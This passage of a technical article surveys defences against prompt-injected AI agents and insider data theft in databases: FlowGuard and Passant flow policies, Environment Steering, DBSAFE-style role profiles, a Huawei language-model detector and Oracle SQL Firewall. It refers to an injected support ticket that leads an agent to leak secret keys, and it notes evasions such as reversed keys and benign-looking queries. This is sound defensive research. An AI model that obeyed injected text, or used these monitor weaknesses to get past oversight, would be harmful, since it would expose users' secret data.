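`POLICY OVER` names the table that the rule covers. `bool_and` is true only if `sanitized` is true for every row that contributed to an output row. Otherwise, FlowGuard removes that output row and returns the rest. In the demonstration, the agent would have received the list of tickets without the attacker's, and no model would have had to decide whether that ticket looked dangerous. The rule fails, though, if the check that sets `sanitized` to true passes a malicious ticket.

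FlowGuard enforces the policy by rewriting the query before it runs. For a count of tickets per customer, the rewritten query would be equivalent to:

```sql
SELECT customer_id, COUNT(*)
FROM support_tickets
GROUP BY customer_id
HAVING bool_and(sanitized);
```

Because the extra condition is part of the query, FlowGuard does not have to store the provenance. Storing it can slow a query by orders of magnitude. The group timed FlowGuard with a different policy, which removed results drawn from too few rows, and found that it added almost no time to most of the benchmark queries. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) reports about 0% overhead for a successor called Passant on five database engines.

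A Passant policy can also specify a destination, which FlowGuard's prompt injection policy does not. An administrator could forbid any flow from `integration_tokens` to `support_messages`, and Passant would then reject a single statement that copied rows from one to the other. It would not have recognised the `INSERT` in the demonstration, because the agent read the keys with one query and copied them into another as plain text, with nothing to show the database where they came from. Summers leaves rules about an agent's whole session to future work, so the case of several permitted queries that together disclose what none discloses alone is also unaddressed.

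Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, take a step towards such rules by recording the agent's session as a database. Each tool has one table for its inputs and another for its outputs. Before a tool runs, the system treats the call as a new row in the input table and checks it against everything the agent has read so far. One of their policies blocks a reply that contains a social security number unless the number belongs to the patient the user asked about. Adapted to the demonstration, and assuming separate tools for reading keys and sending messages, a policy might be:

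```
SINK SendMessageInput M
DIMENSION ReadTokensOutput T
CONSTRAINT NOT contains(M.body, T.secret)
ON FAIL RETRY('Do not send keys to customers')
```

`SINK` names the action that the policy guards, and `DIMENSION` names other records that the policy consults. The policy uses the same search for disclosed values as a rule to block the message, and a key written backwards would still get past it. After a rejection, the agent must write its next call as a SQL statement that selects the values from named tables. This check is stricter because the system can check the values' origin directly.

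### The cost in useful work

The `sanitized` policy would have protected the developer by hiding the attacker's ticket, but it would also have hidden every other unchecked ticket. New tickets start as unchecked, so a request for the latest ones might return nothing. The query above would also leave out a customer with nine checked tickets and one unchecked ticket, even though a ticket count cannot contain an injected instruction. Summers and colleagues call the policy conservative, but they did not measure how much work an agent could still finish under it.

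*Environment Steering* does measure how its own policies affect the user's own tasks. Summers and colleagues tested their system on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents do shopping, coding and everyday tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert them. In one task, the user wants to buy a shirt again, and the agent must open an email to get a verification code. The email also contains an instruction to buy something else. With the model Qwen3 235B, the policies cut successful attacks to about zero. Their effect on the user's tasks depended on how the system responded to a violation. Ending the session reduced task success by 36.2%, apparently in percentage points. Letting the agent try again with only a general warning reduced task success by 10.5%. Telling the agent which rule it had broken, and where it could find acceptable data, raised task success by 6.5% compared with no defence.

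That gain may not carry over to ordinary use. The shopping part of the benchmark pairs each of its 20 user tasks with nine attacks, so the agent is always under attack, and a system that returns it to the user's task also helps it finish. In ordinary use attacks are rare, and any loss in completed tasks depends mostly on how often a rule blocks legitimate work. In the study's one example of this, Kimi K2.5 was already close to perfect on another benchmark, AgentDojo, and completed fewer tasks with the policies on because some of them forbade safe actions. A language model had written most of the policies from a few examples that the researchers had corrected by hand.

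The Supabase ticket would also be a hard case for this system. A support ticket can contain a real problem and an injected instruction in the same text, so a rule based on the text's origin must accept or reject both. AgentDyn includes documents like this, and Summers and colleagues added a policy for them that uses a language model to check the text for instructions to the agent. The decision then depends on a model's judgement, as it did with the Lisbon group's guard. The system also assumes an honest user, so it does not address an attacker like Pandora's Daan Peeters, who types his instructions himself.

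## Role profiles: DBSAFE and its predecessors

In the Supabase demonstration, the agent's login had permission to run every query in the attack. Database researchers had long before faced the same problem with employees who steal data through their own valid logins. They proposed learning from past queries what each kind of employee normally requests, and flagging queries that don't fit. In *DEMIDS*, Chung, Gertz and Levitt proposed an early version that searched audit logs for columns that users tend to request together. They observed that security officers seldom used the protections they already had, partly because their organisations' security policies were imprecise. Software can learn what is normal from a log, so this approach doesn't need a written policy.

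Researchers at Purdue University then developed the idea and measured its error rates. In *Detecting anomalous access patterns in relational databases* (2007), Kamra, Terzi and Bertino applied a simple statistical classifier to logged queries. In *DBSAFE* (2015), Sallam, Bertino and colleagues added an estimate of how much data each query returns, and tested their system with the defence company Northrop Grumman.

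Both systems keep one profile per role. A role is a set of permissions for a job, such as support or marketing, and everyone in that job shares it. A few role profiles are easier to maintain than hundreds of individual ones. Kamra and colleagues add that a profile of one very active user would fit her past queries too closely and raise many false alarms, while a profile of someone who rarely uses the database would be too general to catch many anomalies.

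### From an audit log to a profile

The monitor reduces each query in the log of past queries to a short list of features. It then builds a profile for each role by counting how often each feature appears in that role's queries. Both systems assume that no attacker was active during the logged period.

DBSAFE uses four features: the command, the tables, the columns that the query returns, and the selectivity for each table. It sorts selectivity into three bands. A query that returns up to a third of a table is small, one that returns between one and two thirds is medium, and anything above that is large. This is how DBSAFE would record the shop's query about late orders in Leeds, with and without its `WHERE` line, assuming that most customers have ordered something:

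| Field | With `WHERE` | Without `WHERE` |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `SELECT` | `SELECT` |
| Tables (`customers`, `orders`) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Columns of `customers` (id, name, email, city) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Columns of `orders` (customer id, total, status, note) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Selectivity (`customers`, `orders`) | small, small | large, large |

The 1s mark the tables and columns that the query uses. Only the last field distinguishes the routine lookup from the bulk export.

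Kamra and colleagues recorded which columns appear in the `WHERE` line instead of using a selectivity field, so their system would notice if the line was missing. It could not distinguish `city = 'Leeds'` from `city <> 'Leeds'`, which returns everyone outside Leeds, because both conditions use the same column. DBSAFE can distinguish them if the two results fall into different bands. Sallam and colleagues dropped the `WHERE` columns because earlier experiments had shown that including them did not improve accuracy.

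Kamra and colleagues also compared three levels of detail. The coarse level only counts tables and columns, so it records the Leeds query as two tables and three returned columns. The medium level counts the columns for each table separately, and the fine level records which columns they are, as DBSAFE does.

DBSAFE's bands for result size are very wide. In a table of twelve million customers, a query that returns one customer and a query that returns just under four million both count as small. Sallam and colleagues say that other cut-offs would be easy to adopt, and an organization with large tables would need them.

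### Estimating the volume before the query runs

Sallam and colleagues wanted to judge a query before it runs, so they take its selectivity from the query optimiser, the part of a database that produces the query plan and its row estimates. Counting the returned rows would be more accurate but too late to prevent a theft, and judging the query first also saves the work of running one that will be rejected. If the optimiser estimates that the condition `status = 'late'` will keep 900 of 30,000 orders, the selectivity is 3%, which is small. For a query with several steps, DBSAFE takes the lowest row estimate at any point between the table and the final result, and divides it by the number of rows in the table.

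The optimiser bases its estimates on stored statistics, such as the most common values in each column. When the data changes, the statistics change too, and a query from the training log may move into another band. DBSAFE then corrects the affected counts without rebuilding the whole profile.

In *Monitoring DBMS activity to detect insider threat using query selectivity*, Hegde (2016) estimated selectivity in the monitor's own SQL parser, without using the optimiser or connecting to the database. The estimates closely matched the optimiser's, but the parser handled only simple conditions, not joins, so it could not have assessed the Leeds query.

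The DBSAFE prototype could raise an alert about a theft but could not block the query, because its interceptor only observed the traffic.

### Which role would send this query?

Both systems use a naive Bayes classifier, which asks which role most probably sent the query. For each role *r*, DBSAFE computes this score:

*p*(*r*) × *p*(command | *r*) × ∏ₜ [ *p*(columnsₜ | *r*) × *p*(selectivityₜ | *r*) ]

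The first factor, *p*(*r*), is the role's share of all queries in the log. The second is the share of that role's queries that use the same command. The symbol ∏ₜ means the product of the part in brackets over every table *t* in the database. The classifier is naive because it multiplies the factors as if they were independent, although a role's choice of columns and the amount of data it reads are often correlated. If the role with the highest score is not the user's own role, the system flags the query.

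Suppose the shop's database had only the `customers` table and its log held 1,000 queries, 800 from support and 200 from marketing. Someone now runs the contact-list query:

```sql
SELECT name, email FROM customers;
```

| | Support | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the log | 800 of 1,000 = 0.8 | 200 of 1,000 = 0.2 |
| Command is `SELECT` | 720 of 800 = 0.9 | 200 of 200 = 1 |
| Columns are name and email | 400 of 800 = 0.5 | 150 of 200 = 0.75 |
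| Selectivity is large | 8 of 800 = 0.01 | 120 of 200 = 0.6 |
| Score (product) | 0.0036 | 0.09 |

Marketing's score is 25 times support's, so the query is normal from a marketing login and anomalous from a support login. Selectivity determines which role scores higher here. If the query had asked for one customer, and small results made up 760 of support's queries and 50 of marketing's, the scores would be 0.342 for support and 0.0375 for marketing.

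Because the factors are multiplied, a single feature that a role has never shown before reduces its score to 0. Suppose marketing also requests the city, for a regional newsletter. It has never requested name, email and city together, while support has done so four times. One of marketing's factors is therefore 0, so its score is 0, and the system flags the query even though large exports are typical of marketing.

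Kamra and colleagues prevent this with smoothing, which replaces each observed share with a slightly adjusted one:

(*n* + *m* × *s*) / (*N* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of the role's queries that have the feature, *N* is the role's total number of queries, and *s* is the feature's share of the whole log. The constant *m*, which they set to 100 in their tests, has the same effect as adding 100 imaginary queries with the same mix as the log. For marketing's new columns, the result is (0 + 100 × 0.004) / (200 + 100), or about 0.0013. With every feature adjusted this way, marketing scores 0.000115 and support 0.000082, so the newsletter query passes.

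The rule only compares roles with each other, so a query that no role has ever sent raises no alert if the user's own role scores highest. DBSAFE partly covers this gap by logging a warning whenever a query uses a column that the role never used during training.

### Groups of users without roles

For databases without roles, Kamra and colleagues group the logged queries into clusters of similar ones, using a distance that grows with the number of tables and columns on which two queries differ. They assign each user to the cluster that contains most of that user's queries, then use the cluster in place of a role in the naive Bayes rule.

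They also tried a test that needs only the user's own cluster. It takes a new query's distance from the cluster's centre, subtracts the median distance, multiplies by 0.6745 and divides by the MAD, the median amount by which distances differ from that median. A result above 1.5 or below −1.5 marks the query as an outlier. If the median distance is 2, the MAD is 0.5 and a new query's distance is 4, the result is 0.6745 × 2 / 0.5, or about 2.7, so the system flags the query.

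On simulated data, naive Bayes with clusters raised very few false alarms. The outlier test missed most anomalies because they were ordinary queries issued under another user's name, and so were close to the rest. It did better on queries with randomly chosen tables and columns, particularly when normal use was concentrated on a few tables.

### What the tests measured

Kamra and colleagues tested naive Bayes on a real log of 8,368 queries that eight applications had sent to a database of 130 tables. The log contained no roles, so they treated each application as a role. They created each anomaly by attributing a normal query to a different application.

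| Level of detail | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2.6% | 19.2% |
| Medium | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| Fine | 2.4% | 17.9% |

The false-negative rate is the share of anomalies that raise no alert, so recall was above 97%. The rate is probably low because of how the researchers made the anomalies, which were normal queries with false labels. At the medium level, the classifier assigned 17.1% of normal queries to the wrong application. A relabelled query escapes detection only if the classifier's wrong answer matches the false label. With seven wrong answers available, that should happen for about one in seven misclassified queries if the labels are random, and 17.1% divided by seven is 2.4%. The test shows how well the classifier can tell eight programs apart, but not how it would treat a query that none of them normally sends.

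The false-positive rate is high in any case. A rate of 17.1% would produce about 1,700 false alarms in the earlier example of 10,000 queries with 50 attacks.

Sallam and colleagues ran a more realistic test over several weeks in the summer of 2014. Their database copied the structure of a real government medical database but contained artificial records. One team did ordinary work, and some of its members secretly tried to steal data. A second team, the defenders, had to catch them without knowing who they were. Automated traffic added more harmless queries, as well as attacks that read social security or passport numbers or created new users. In a first run without DBSAFE, the defenders recognised none of the attempts.

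DBSAFE flagged most of the attacks, but also many harmless queries. Naive Bayes had a false-positive rate of 31.64% when warnings were counted as alerts. A simpler binary classifier, which flags any feature that is new for the role, had a rate of 70.47% because a single additional column can trigger it. Sallam and colleagues call the false positives "unacceptably high".

A project poster from CERIAS, Purdue's security research centre, also gives results for people who judged the output of the first prototype. Its false-positive rates are a few points above those in the paper. For the queries that the software managed to parse, it lists:

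| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, alerts only | 61.0% | 19.8% |
| Naive Bayes, alerts and warnings | 88.8% | 34.8% |
| Naive Bayes, human evaluation | 58.1% | 11.8% |
| Binary | 89.2% | 75.7% |
| Binary, human evaluation | 65.2% | 18.1% |

People removed many of the false alarms but also dismissed real attacks. With unparsed queries included, naive Bayes with warnings flagged only 60.9% of attacks.

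Further experiments on synthetic data pointed to three causes of the false positives: too little training data, logs of very different lengths, and queries that several roles have in common. In a simulation with five roles that shared more than a tenth of their queries, the classifier always flagged the queries of a role whose log was less than a tenth as long as the longest one. This happens because the formula includes *p*(*r*), which in the shop's log is four times as high for support as for marketing. If a query is equally typical of both, the classifier always assigns it to support and raises a false alarm when marketing issues it. Sallam and colleagues proposed lengthening short logs by repeating some of their queries, or letting a query belong to several roles.

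An independent group, Costante, den Hartog and colleagues (2014), had found the same weakness. In *Hunting the Unknown*, they rebuilt the 2007 method with one profile per user. On 2.3 million real transactions from a large IT company, its false-positive rate was between 12% and 15%, depending on the level of detail. On simulated hospital data, the rate was about 70%, or between 40% and 51% with one profile per role. They attribute this partly to naive Bayes, which works best when all users are about equally active. The method detected all 107 malicious queries in the company test, but these were fairly easy to detect because they requested information that staff normally never read, such as other employees' passwords.

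### How often and how much in total

All these methods judge one query at a time. A support employee who normally looks up 40 customers a day could look up 4,000, and each lookup would have the same four features as before.

In *Detection of Temporal Insider Threats to Relational Databases*, Sallam and Bertino (2017) added profiles of access frequency. Their system learns how often a user normally accesses the data and logs departures from that pattern as they happen. In her dissertation, *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats*, Sallam tracks how often users run periodic queries and how often they refer to particular tables and rows. A profile of periodic queries could accept marketing's quarterly export but flag a second one in the same week, if the training log covered several quarters.

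Query frequency alone does not show how much data someone has collected. Sallam and Bertino (2018), in *Detection of Temporal Data Ex-Filtration Threats to Relational Databases*, look for unusually large amounts of retrieved data in single queries, sequences of queries and whole database sessions. This is meant to catch insiders who split a theft into several queries and combine the results. For the shop, each query is small, but a session total would count 4,000 lookups as 4,000 customers.

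Both kinds of profile are harder to interpret when an agent sends the queries. An agent sends more queries when more employees use it, or when a badly written query makes it retry. If the log records the person behind each request, the monitor can count each person's queries separately, so that heavy use across the office is not mistaken for theft.

### An agent with no rival role

Suppose the shop now replaces both departments' direct access with one AI agent that uses a single login. The database then has only one role, so the naive Bayes rule computes only one score, which is always the highest, and the system never raises an alert. Adding a second role for the invoice program would help very little, because the system would flag the agent only for queries more typical of invoicing than of the agent's own work.

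A one-class method avoids the problem by comparing a query only with the profile of the account that sent it. Kamra and colleagues' outlier test works this way, and so does Costante and colleagues' system. The latter keeps a histogram of how often each value of each feature has occurred, and raises an alert if any value in a query is rarer than a threshold. With the threshold at zero, only values that never occurred in training trigger an alert. On the company data, this system also detected all 107 malicious queries, with a false-positive rate of 1.65%. The comparison with naive Bayes is not entirely fair because the new system also used features such as the time and the IP address, but initial tests suggested that more features would not have helped naive Bayes much.

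Even a false-alarm rate of 1.65% meant 11,596 false alarms in about 705,000 queries. Costante and colleagues cite 0.01% as the rate at which network traffic monitors become usable in practice. Their system reports which feature caused an alert, and a security officer can mark the value as harmless with a few clicks. Seven such corrections reduced the false alarms to 318, or 0.05%. The corrections depend on the officer's judgement, because a value wrongly marked as harmless will not raise an alert for that account again.

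A one-class method is still weakened by the mixed baseline of a shared account. In the agent's combined log, 92% of queries use `SELECT`, 55% involve name and email, and 12.8% return large results. The contact-list query is ordinary on all three measures, and a threshold high enough to flag it would also flag every newsletter. In Support's old profile, only 1% of queries returned large results, so a 2% threshold would have flagged the same query there.

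The shop could restore that contrast by sending the monitor the identity of the person the agent is working for. The monitor could then check a query written for a support employee against a profile trained on the agent's queries for support staff. The naive Bayes rule would also have several roles to compare again. This would not have stopped the Supabase attack, because developers may read the secret keys regularly.

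Separate profiles for each task would be more precise. Sallam and colleagues suggest something similar for human users, with one profile for normal operation and another for emergencies. With task profiles, reading `integration_tokens` would raise an alert if the agent's task was to list support tickets, but not if it was to repair an integration. The monitor would have to identify the task from the developer's request alone; otherwise, the attacker's ticket could influence the choice of profile. A hostile user who types his own requests could still get the repair profile by describing his task as a repair.

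Narrow tasks also bring back the shortage of training data. A data agent that answers open-ended questions may do some tasks only a few times a month and choose different columns each time. DBSAFE's binary classifier already failed on small variations like these in queries written by people. A later approach replaces the hand-picked features with ones that a language model learns from the SQL text.

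More training data would not help detect attacks that leave the four features unchanged. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who study natural-language interfaces to databases, warn that attackers can manipulate the language model into leaking confidential data through seemingly benign queries. Costante and colleagues had simulated a comparable case with a human user, a general practitioner who treats only minor illnesses but opens the records of patients with HIV. Their system detected none of his 26 queries when it used only the SQL and its context, and 21 when the profile also included the diseases and patients in the results.

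## A language-model detector for SQL: the Huawei study of 2025

In 2025 Shlezinger and colleagues at Huawei built a detector that uses features learned by a language model instead of hand-picked ones like DBSAFE's. It has two tiers. The first looks for queries unlike anyone's at the company, which an outsider with a stolen login may send because he does not know the company's habits. An employee using a colleague's login knows those habits, but his queries may still be unusual for that colleague, so the second tier tries to catch him by predicting who wrote each query.

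*Data Provenance Aggregation and Structural Descriptors for Query-Template Identification* (Pintor, Costa and Moreira, 2026) describes UDAD, a system related to the Huawei detector. It also converts SQL statements into lists of numbers and uses a neural network to find the unusual ones.

### From SQL text to 768 numbers

The detector first replaces the literal values in a query with placeholders. The result is a query template, which is the same for all queries of the same form. Suppose the shop's marketing department sends these two queries:

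```sql
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE city = 'Leeds';
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE city = 'York';
```

Both become:

```sql
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE city = ?;
```

The template then goes to DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) report in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* that it is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of BERT's language understanding. Speed matters because a monitor has to process every query.

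The Huawei group trained DistilBERT further on SQL by hiding some of the words and having the model predict them. Given `SELECT name, ___ FROM customers`, for example, it should learn that `email` is a likely answer and `delivery_note` is not. This training needs no labels, but it does need a learning period in which nobody attacks the database.

For each query, the group takes a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, from the model's last layer. Similar texts tend to get similar embeddings. If marketing adds the city to its usual request for names and email addresses, the new embedding should be close to the old one. The naive Bayes profile in the previous section gave the same query a score of 0 until smoothing corrected it.

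Embeddings also have disadvantages. An analyst cannot interpret any of the 768 numbers, so an alert cannot identify the column that caused it. Queries with similar text can also have very different effects, for example when one is missing the other's `WHERE` clause. DBSAFE's selectivity field recorded this difference, but the Huawei detector uses only the text.

### Three outlier detectors

Tier one gives each embedding to three outlier detectors. Two of them, principal component analysis (PCA) and the autoencoder, work by compression. As *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains, such a detector learns to shorten normal data and restore it with little error. It should restore unusual data less accurately, so the error can serve as an anomaly score. For an embedding *x* and its restored version *x̂*, the score is the sum of the squared differences:

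*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

Suppose an embedding had two numbers instead of 768, and the two were always equal in normal queries. PCA could then store each query as a single number, its position along the diagonal. It would restore a query at (3, 3) exactly, for a score of 0. It would restore a query at (4, 0) as (2, 2), the nearest point on the diagonal, for a score of 2² + 2² = 8. PCA can only learn straight-line patterns like this one. An autoencoder is a neural network that also compresses and restores embeddings, but it can learn curved patterns too.

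The one-class support vector machine (SVM) instead learns a boundary around the normal data and flags whatever falls outside it. A very loose boundary would raise no false alarms but miss most attacks, so the developer sets the tradeoff with a parameter called ν. If ν is 0.01, at most 1% of the training data may lie outside the boundary, and the false-positive rate on similar data should be roughly 1%.

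Each method can catch anomalies that another misses. If normal queries in the two-number example lie between (0, 0) and (5, 5), PCA still gives a query at (30, 30) a score of 0 because it is on the diagonal, but the query is far outside any sensible boundary around the normal ones.

The Huawei group's method puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, and raises an alert when the average exceeds the upper limit of the scores from the learning period. Averaging can hide an anomaly that only one detector recognises. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 average 0.4, the same as three scores of 0.4. The group found that the one-class SVM usually gave the highest scores, but that PCA and the autoencoder were sometimes better at revealing a particular anomaly.

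The choice of embeddings may matter more than the combination of detectors. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared many embeddings and detectors on ordinary text such as news and social media posts. Embedding quality strongly affected the results, but deep-learning detectors did no better than simpler ones such as the one-class SVM. If this is also true of SQL, developers would gain more by comparing embedding models than by adding detectors. The Huawei group used only DistilBERT embeddings in tier one.

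### Predicting who wrote the query

For tier two, the group trained a classifier on queries labelled with the user who sent them. Given a new query, it assigns each user a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Naive Bayes profiles also identify the most probable sender, but the Huawei detector sets a minimum probability for each user as well.

To set these minimums, the group runs the classifier on validation queries, which are normal queries kept out of the training data. Its worked example has 11 users, numbered 0 to 10. The classifier assigns the first validation query to user 2 with a probability of 0.956105, and the second to user 5 with 0.936215. Each user's minimum is the lowest probability with which the classifier assigned a validation query to that user. For user 2 this is 0.867791, from the 23rd query, and for user 5 it is 0.892686, from the 42nd.

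Suppose three new queries now arrive from user 2's login, with these invented probabilities:

| Most probable writer | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User 2 | 0.93 | No alert |
| User 2 | 0.84 | Alert, because 0.84 is below 0.867791 |
| User 5 | 0.91 | Alert, because the classifier chose another user |

A rule based only on the most probable writer would have passed the query with 0.84. The group also allows a confidence interval around each threshold, so a query just below the threshold may still pass.

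A single odd validation query can set the threshold too low. If the classifier had assigned one validation query to user 2 with a probability of 0.40, the threshold would have been 0.40 and the query with 0.84 would not have raised an alert. Collecting more validation queries does not solve the problem, because the lowest value can only fall or stay the same as the set grows. If new harmless queries resemble the validation queries, the chance that one of them scores below all *n* earlier ones is 1/(*n* + 1). With 99 validation queries for a user, that is 1%, and with 999 it is 0.1%. With a larger validation set, the detector therefore raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer intruders. The group could have set the threshold just above the lowest 1% of validation queries, so that a single odd query in a large set would hardly move it.

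Neither tier is suited to catching an employee who steals data through his own login with the kind of queries he usually writes. Tier one classifies the queries as normal, and tier two correctly attributes them to him.

### Scores by training size

The group tested tier two on two datasets that it had simulated or generated locally, one of long queries and one of short queries. The short queries came from three groups of users: finance, human resources and database administrators. The long set had more users to tell apart. The group trained tier two on 85% of the labelled data, with equal numbers of queries for each user, and tested it on the other 15%. It ran each experiment five times.

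The study compared six models: DistilBERT, the original BERT, Meta's LLaMA, SetFit, and two older kinds of neural network, the LSTM and the Bi-LSTM. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time from start to end, and a Bi-LSTM processes it in both directions.

SetFit is a method for training a text classifier with few labelled examples. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) describes its two steps. The first trains an embedding model on pairs of examples, so that two texts with the same label get similar embeddings and two with different labels do not. The second trains a simple classifier on those embeddings. Pairing produces more training data from a small dataset, because *K* examples can form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 labelled queries yield 1,225.

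The group's main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either precision or recall is low. The shop's monitor in the first section had a recall of 80% and a precision of 17%, so its F1 score was 0.28. At the largest training size on long queries, DistilBERT had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.94, for an F1 score of 0.95.

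| Dataset and training size | SetFit | DistilBERT | BERT | LLaMA | Bi-LSTM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 60,000 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Long, 240,000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Long, 390,000 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Long, 540,000 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Long, 660,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
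| Short, 7,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Short, 12,000 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Short, 17,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

On long queries, SetFit's lead over DistilBERT shrank from 0.23 with the smallest training set to 0.02 with the largest. Tunstall and colleagues had found a similar pattern on ordinary text, where SetFit's average lead over standard training fell from 19.3 points with 8 examples per label to 5.6 with 64. The Huawei group recommends SetFit when labelled data is limited. Its results on long queries support this, but on short queries DistilBERT beat SetFit with the smallest training set, and BERT beat it with the middle one.

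Training the LSTM on eleven times as much data raised its score on long queries only from 0.15 to 0.19, while the closely related Bi-LSTM reached 0.91. The LSTM's training probably failed, so its score is weak evidence that older networks are unsuitable.

LLaMA is the largest model in the comparison, but it scored lowest of the four pretrained models at every dataset size except the largest on long queries. The group attributes this to the limited amount of data. A company building such a classifier would therefore have little reason to pay for a larger model.

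### What the scores measure

The F1 scores appear to measure how well a model matches queries to users, not how well it detects attacks. If so, recall is the share of a user's own queries that the classifier assigns to that user, and the rest are false alarms. On long queries at the largest size, DistilBERT's recall of 0.94 would mean a false-positive rate of about 6%. SetFit's recall of 0.98 would mean a rate of about 2%, the same as the shop's monitor. Queries assigned to the right user but below the threshold would add to these false alarms.

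The evidence for tier one is weaker, because the group presents it mainly as plots of anomaly scores. Some queries in the plots score much higher than the rest, and the group says the average of the three detectors clearly separates normal from abnormal queries. The group gives no recall or false-positive rate, so readers cannot compare tier one with DBSAFE. It also concludes that its techniques outperform the state of the art, but it compares the six models it trained only with each other, not with any earlier database monitor.

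The training sizes are also hard to reconcile with the data, because the study reports far fewer unique queries than 660,000. The group may have counted SetFit's training pairs instead of queries. It set SetFit's number of iterations to 20, which, according to Hugging Face's *SetFit Sampling Strategies*, produces 20 pairs with matching labels and 20 with different labels for each example. If so, 60,000 pairs would come from 1,500 queries and 12,000 pairs from 300, which is plausible. But 660,000 pairs would need 16,500 queries and 17,000 pairs would need 425, and both are more than the study reports. Counting pairs also would not explain the LSTM's figures, since an LSTM classifier does not train on such pairs.

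If the group repeated queries to reach these sizes before setting aside the test data, copies of the same query would be in both the training and test data, and a model could score well by memorising them. The highest scores, which come from the largest sizes, would then be the least reliable.

The group also removed duplicates when it prepared the queries, so a query that an employee sends every morning counts no more than one she sent once by mistake. The detector doesn't measure query volume either, so it would give each of the support employee's 4,000 lookups the same tier-one score.

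The placeholders also hide whose data a query reads. Pintor and colleagues give an example of two queries from one template that differ only in the customer they name. The first uses one customer record and two orders, and the second uses a different customer record and one order. With placeholders, the two texts would be identical. Pintor and colleagues instead describe a query by its provenance, the rows used to produce its result. In a test on 12,500 queries, they could identify a query's template from provenance alone. They did not test attacks. Their method also needs the provenance of the result, so it could not stop a query before it ran.

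The Huawei group did not test any queries written by an AI agent. Its classifier can use any habit that distinguishes one person's SQL from another's, such as the order of columns or the abbreviations for table names. If an agent writes the SQL for the whole office, those habits are the agent's own, and the classifier has to distinguish employees mostly by their choice of tables and columns. If the agent's login is the monitor's only label, tier two never raises an alert, just as naive Bayes never does with a single role. Tier one is a one-class method and could still work, but only if the agent's normal queries are similar enough for an attack to stand out.

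## Oracle's SQL Firewall and the query habits of AI agents

The first tier of the Huawei detector could work on an AI agent only if the agent's normal queries resemble one another. SQL Firewall, a feature of Oracle's database since version 23ai, requires more than resemblance, because it treats any statement missing from a list of permitted statements as a violation. MySQL has a similar firewall, which matches statements against accepted patterns.

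### From recorded statements to a list

According to Oracle, an administrator switches the firewall on, records the normal activity of the account they want to protect, and then enforces a list made from that record. During the recording, the application does its usual work through the account. The firewall stores each statement that runs successfully, along with the connection's client IP address, program name and operating-system user.

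According to an Oracle FAQ (2024), the firewall compares SQL statements by first removing comments and extra spaces and replacing the literal values in each one. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the remaining text and the full names of the tables and other objects the statement uses. Oracle calls this hash a SQL signature, although it identifies a permitted statement rather than a known attack. Marketing's queries for customers in Leeds and in York would have the same hash.

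The administrator can enforce the list of statements, the list of connection details, or both. By default, Oracle's firewall logs a violation and lets the statement run. With blocking turned on, the firewall rejects an unlisted statement with an error but keeps the session open, and it ends an unlisted connection. It checks connection details only when the session begins.

Because the firewall runs inside the database, an attacker can't get past it by using an alternative name for a table. In Oracle's own tests, enforcement added at most 1.5% to the processor time of each transaction. The firewall checks each statement after the database has compiled it and verified the account's privileges. An agent's misspelled column name therefore probably causes no violation, and neither does a hijacked agent's attempt to read a table its account has no privilege to read. To find those attempts, an administrator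 also needs the ordinary audit log.

### Fixed applications and improvised queries

The method suits the shop's invoice program well. A programmer wrote its few statements, and it sends the same ones every month with different values. If an attacker injects a `UNION` that pulls in another table, the statement's structure changes, and the firewall can flag it without a description of the attack.

Oracle recommends statement lists for application accounts of this kind. For people who write their own queries, it calls such lists "usually not appropriate" and suggests checking only the connection details. A data agent is more like those people than like the invoice program. Checking its connection is still useful for detecting a thief who logs in from his own computer with the agent's password, but it would not detect a prompt injection, because the injected query comes from the agent's own server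 under its own login.

Oracle also claims in the FAQ that SQL Firewall has no false positives, since a statement is either on the list or not. That only means the matching makes no mistakes. Elsewhere, Oracle accepts that an unlisted statement may be an attack or one the user has not run before. The number of false alarms therefore depends on how often an account sends a new statement.

### How agents query

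Agents send many queries that users did not ask for. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues at Berkeley, 2025) describes 44 traces of OpenAI's o3 model attempting 22 tasks twice each. Every task required data from two databases, such as customer records in one and their upvotes in the other. About half the traces ended in a correct answer. The researchers labelled each action by hand, then repeated the experiment with hints in the prompt, such as which column held the relevant information.

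| Average per trace | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring tables | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| Exploring specific columns | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Attempting part of the query | 4.28 | 2.71 |
| Attempting the entire query | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| All SQL queries | 12.67 | 10.38 |

Only about one query in ten attempted the whole answer. Exploration usually came first and attempts at an answer later, but every kind of activity occurred throughout the traces. A monitor that expected schema reads only at the start of a session would therefore raise false alarms. A strict cap on queries would make the agent less useful. In the group's tests on a public benchmark, success rates rose by 14% to 70% when the model could make more attempts.

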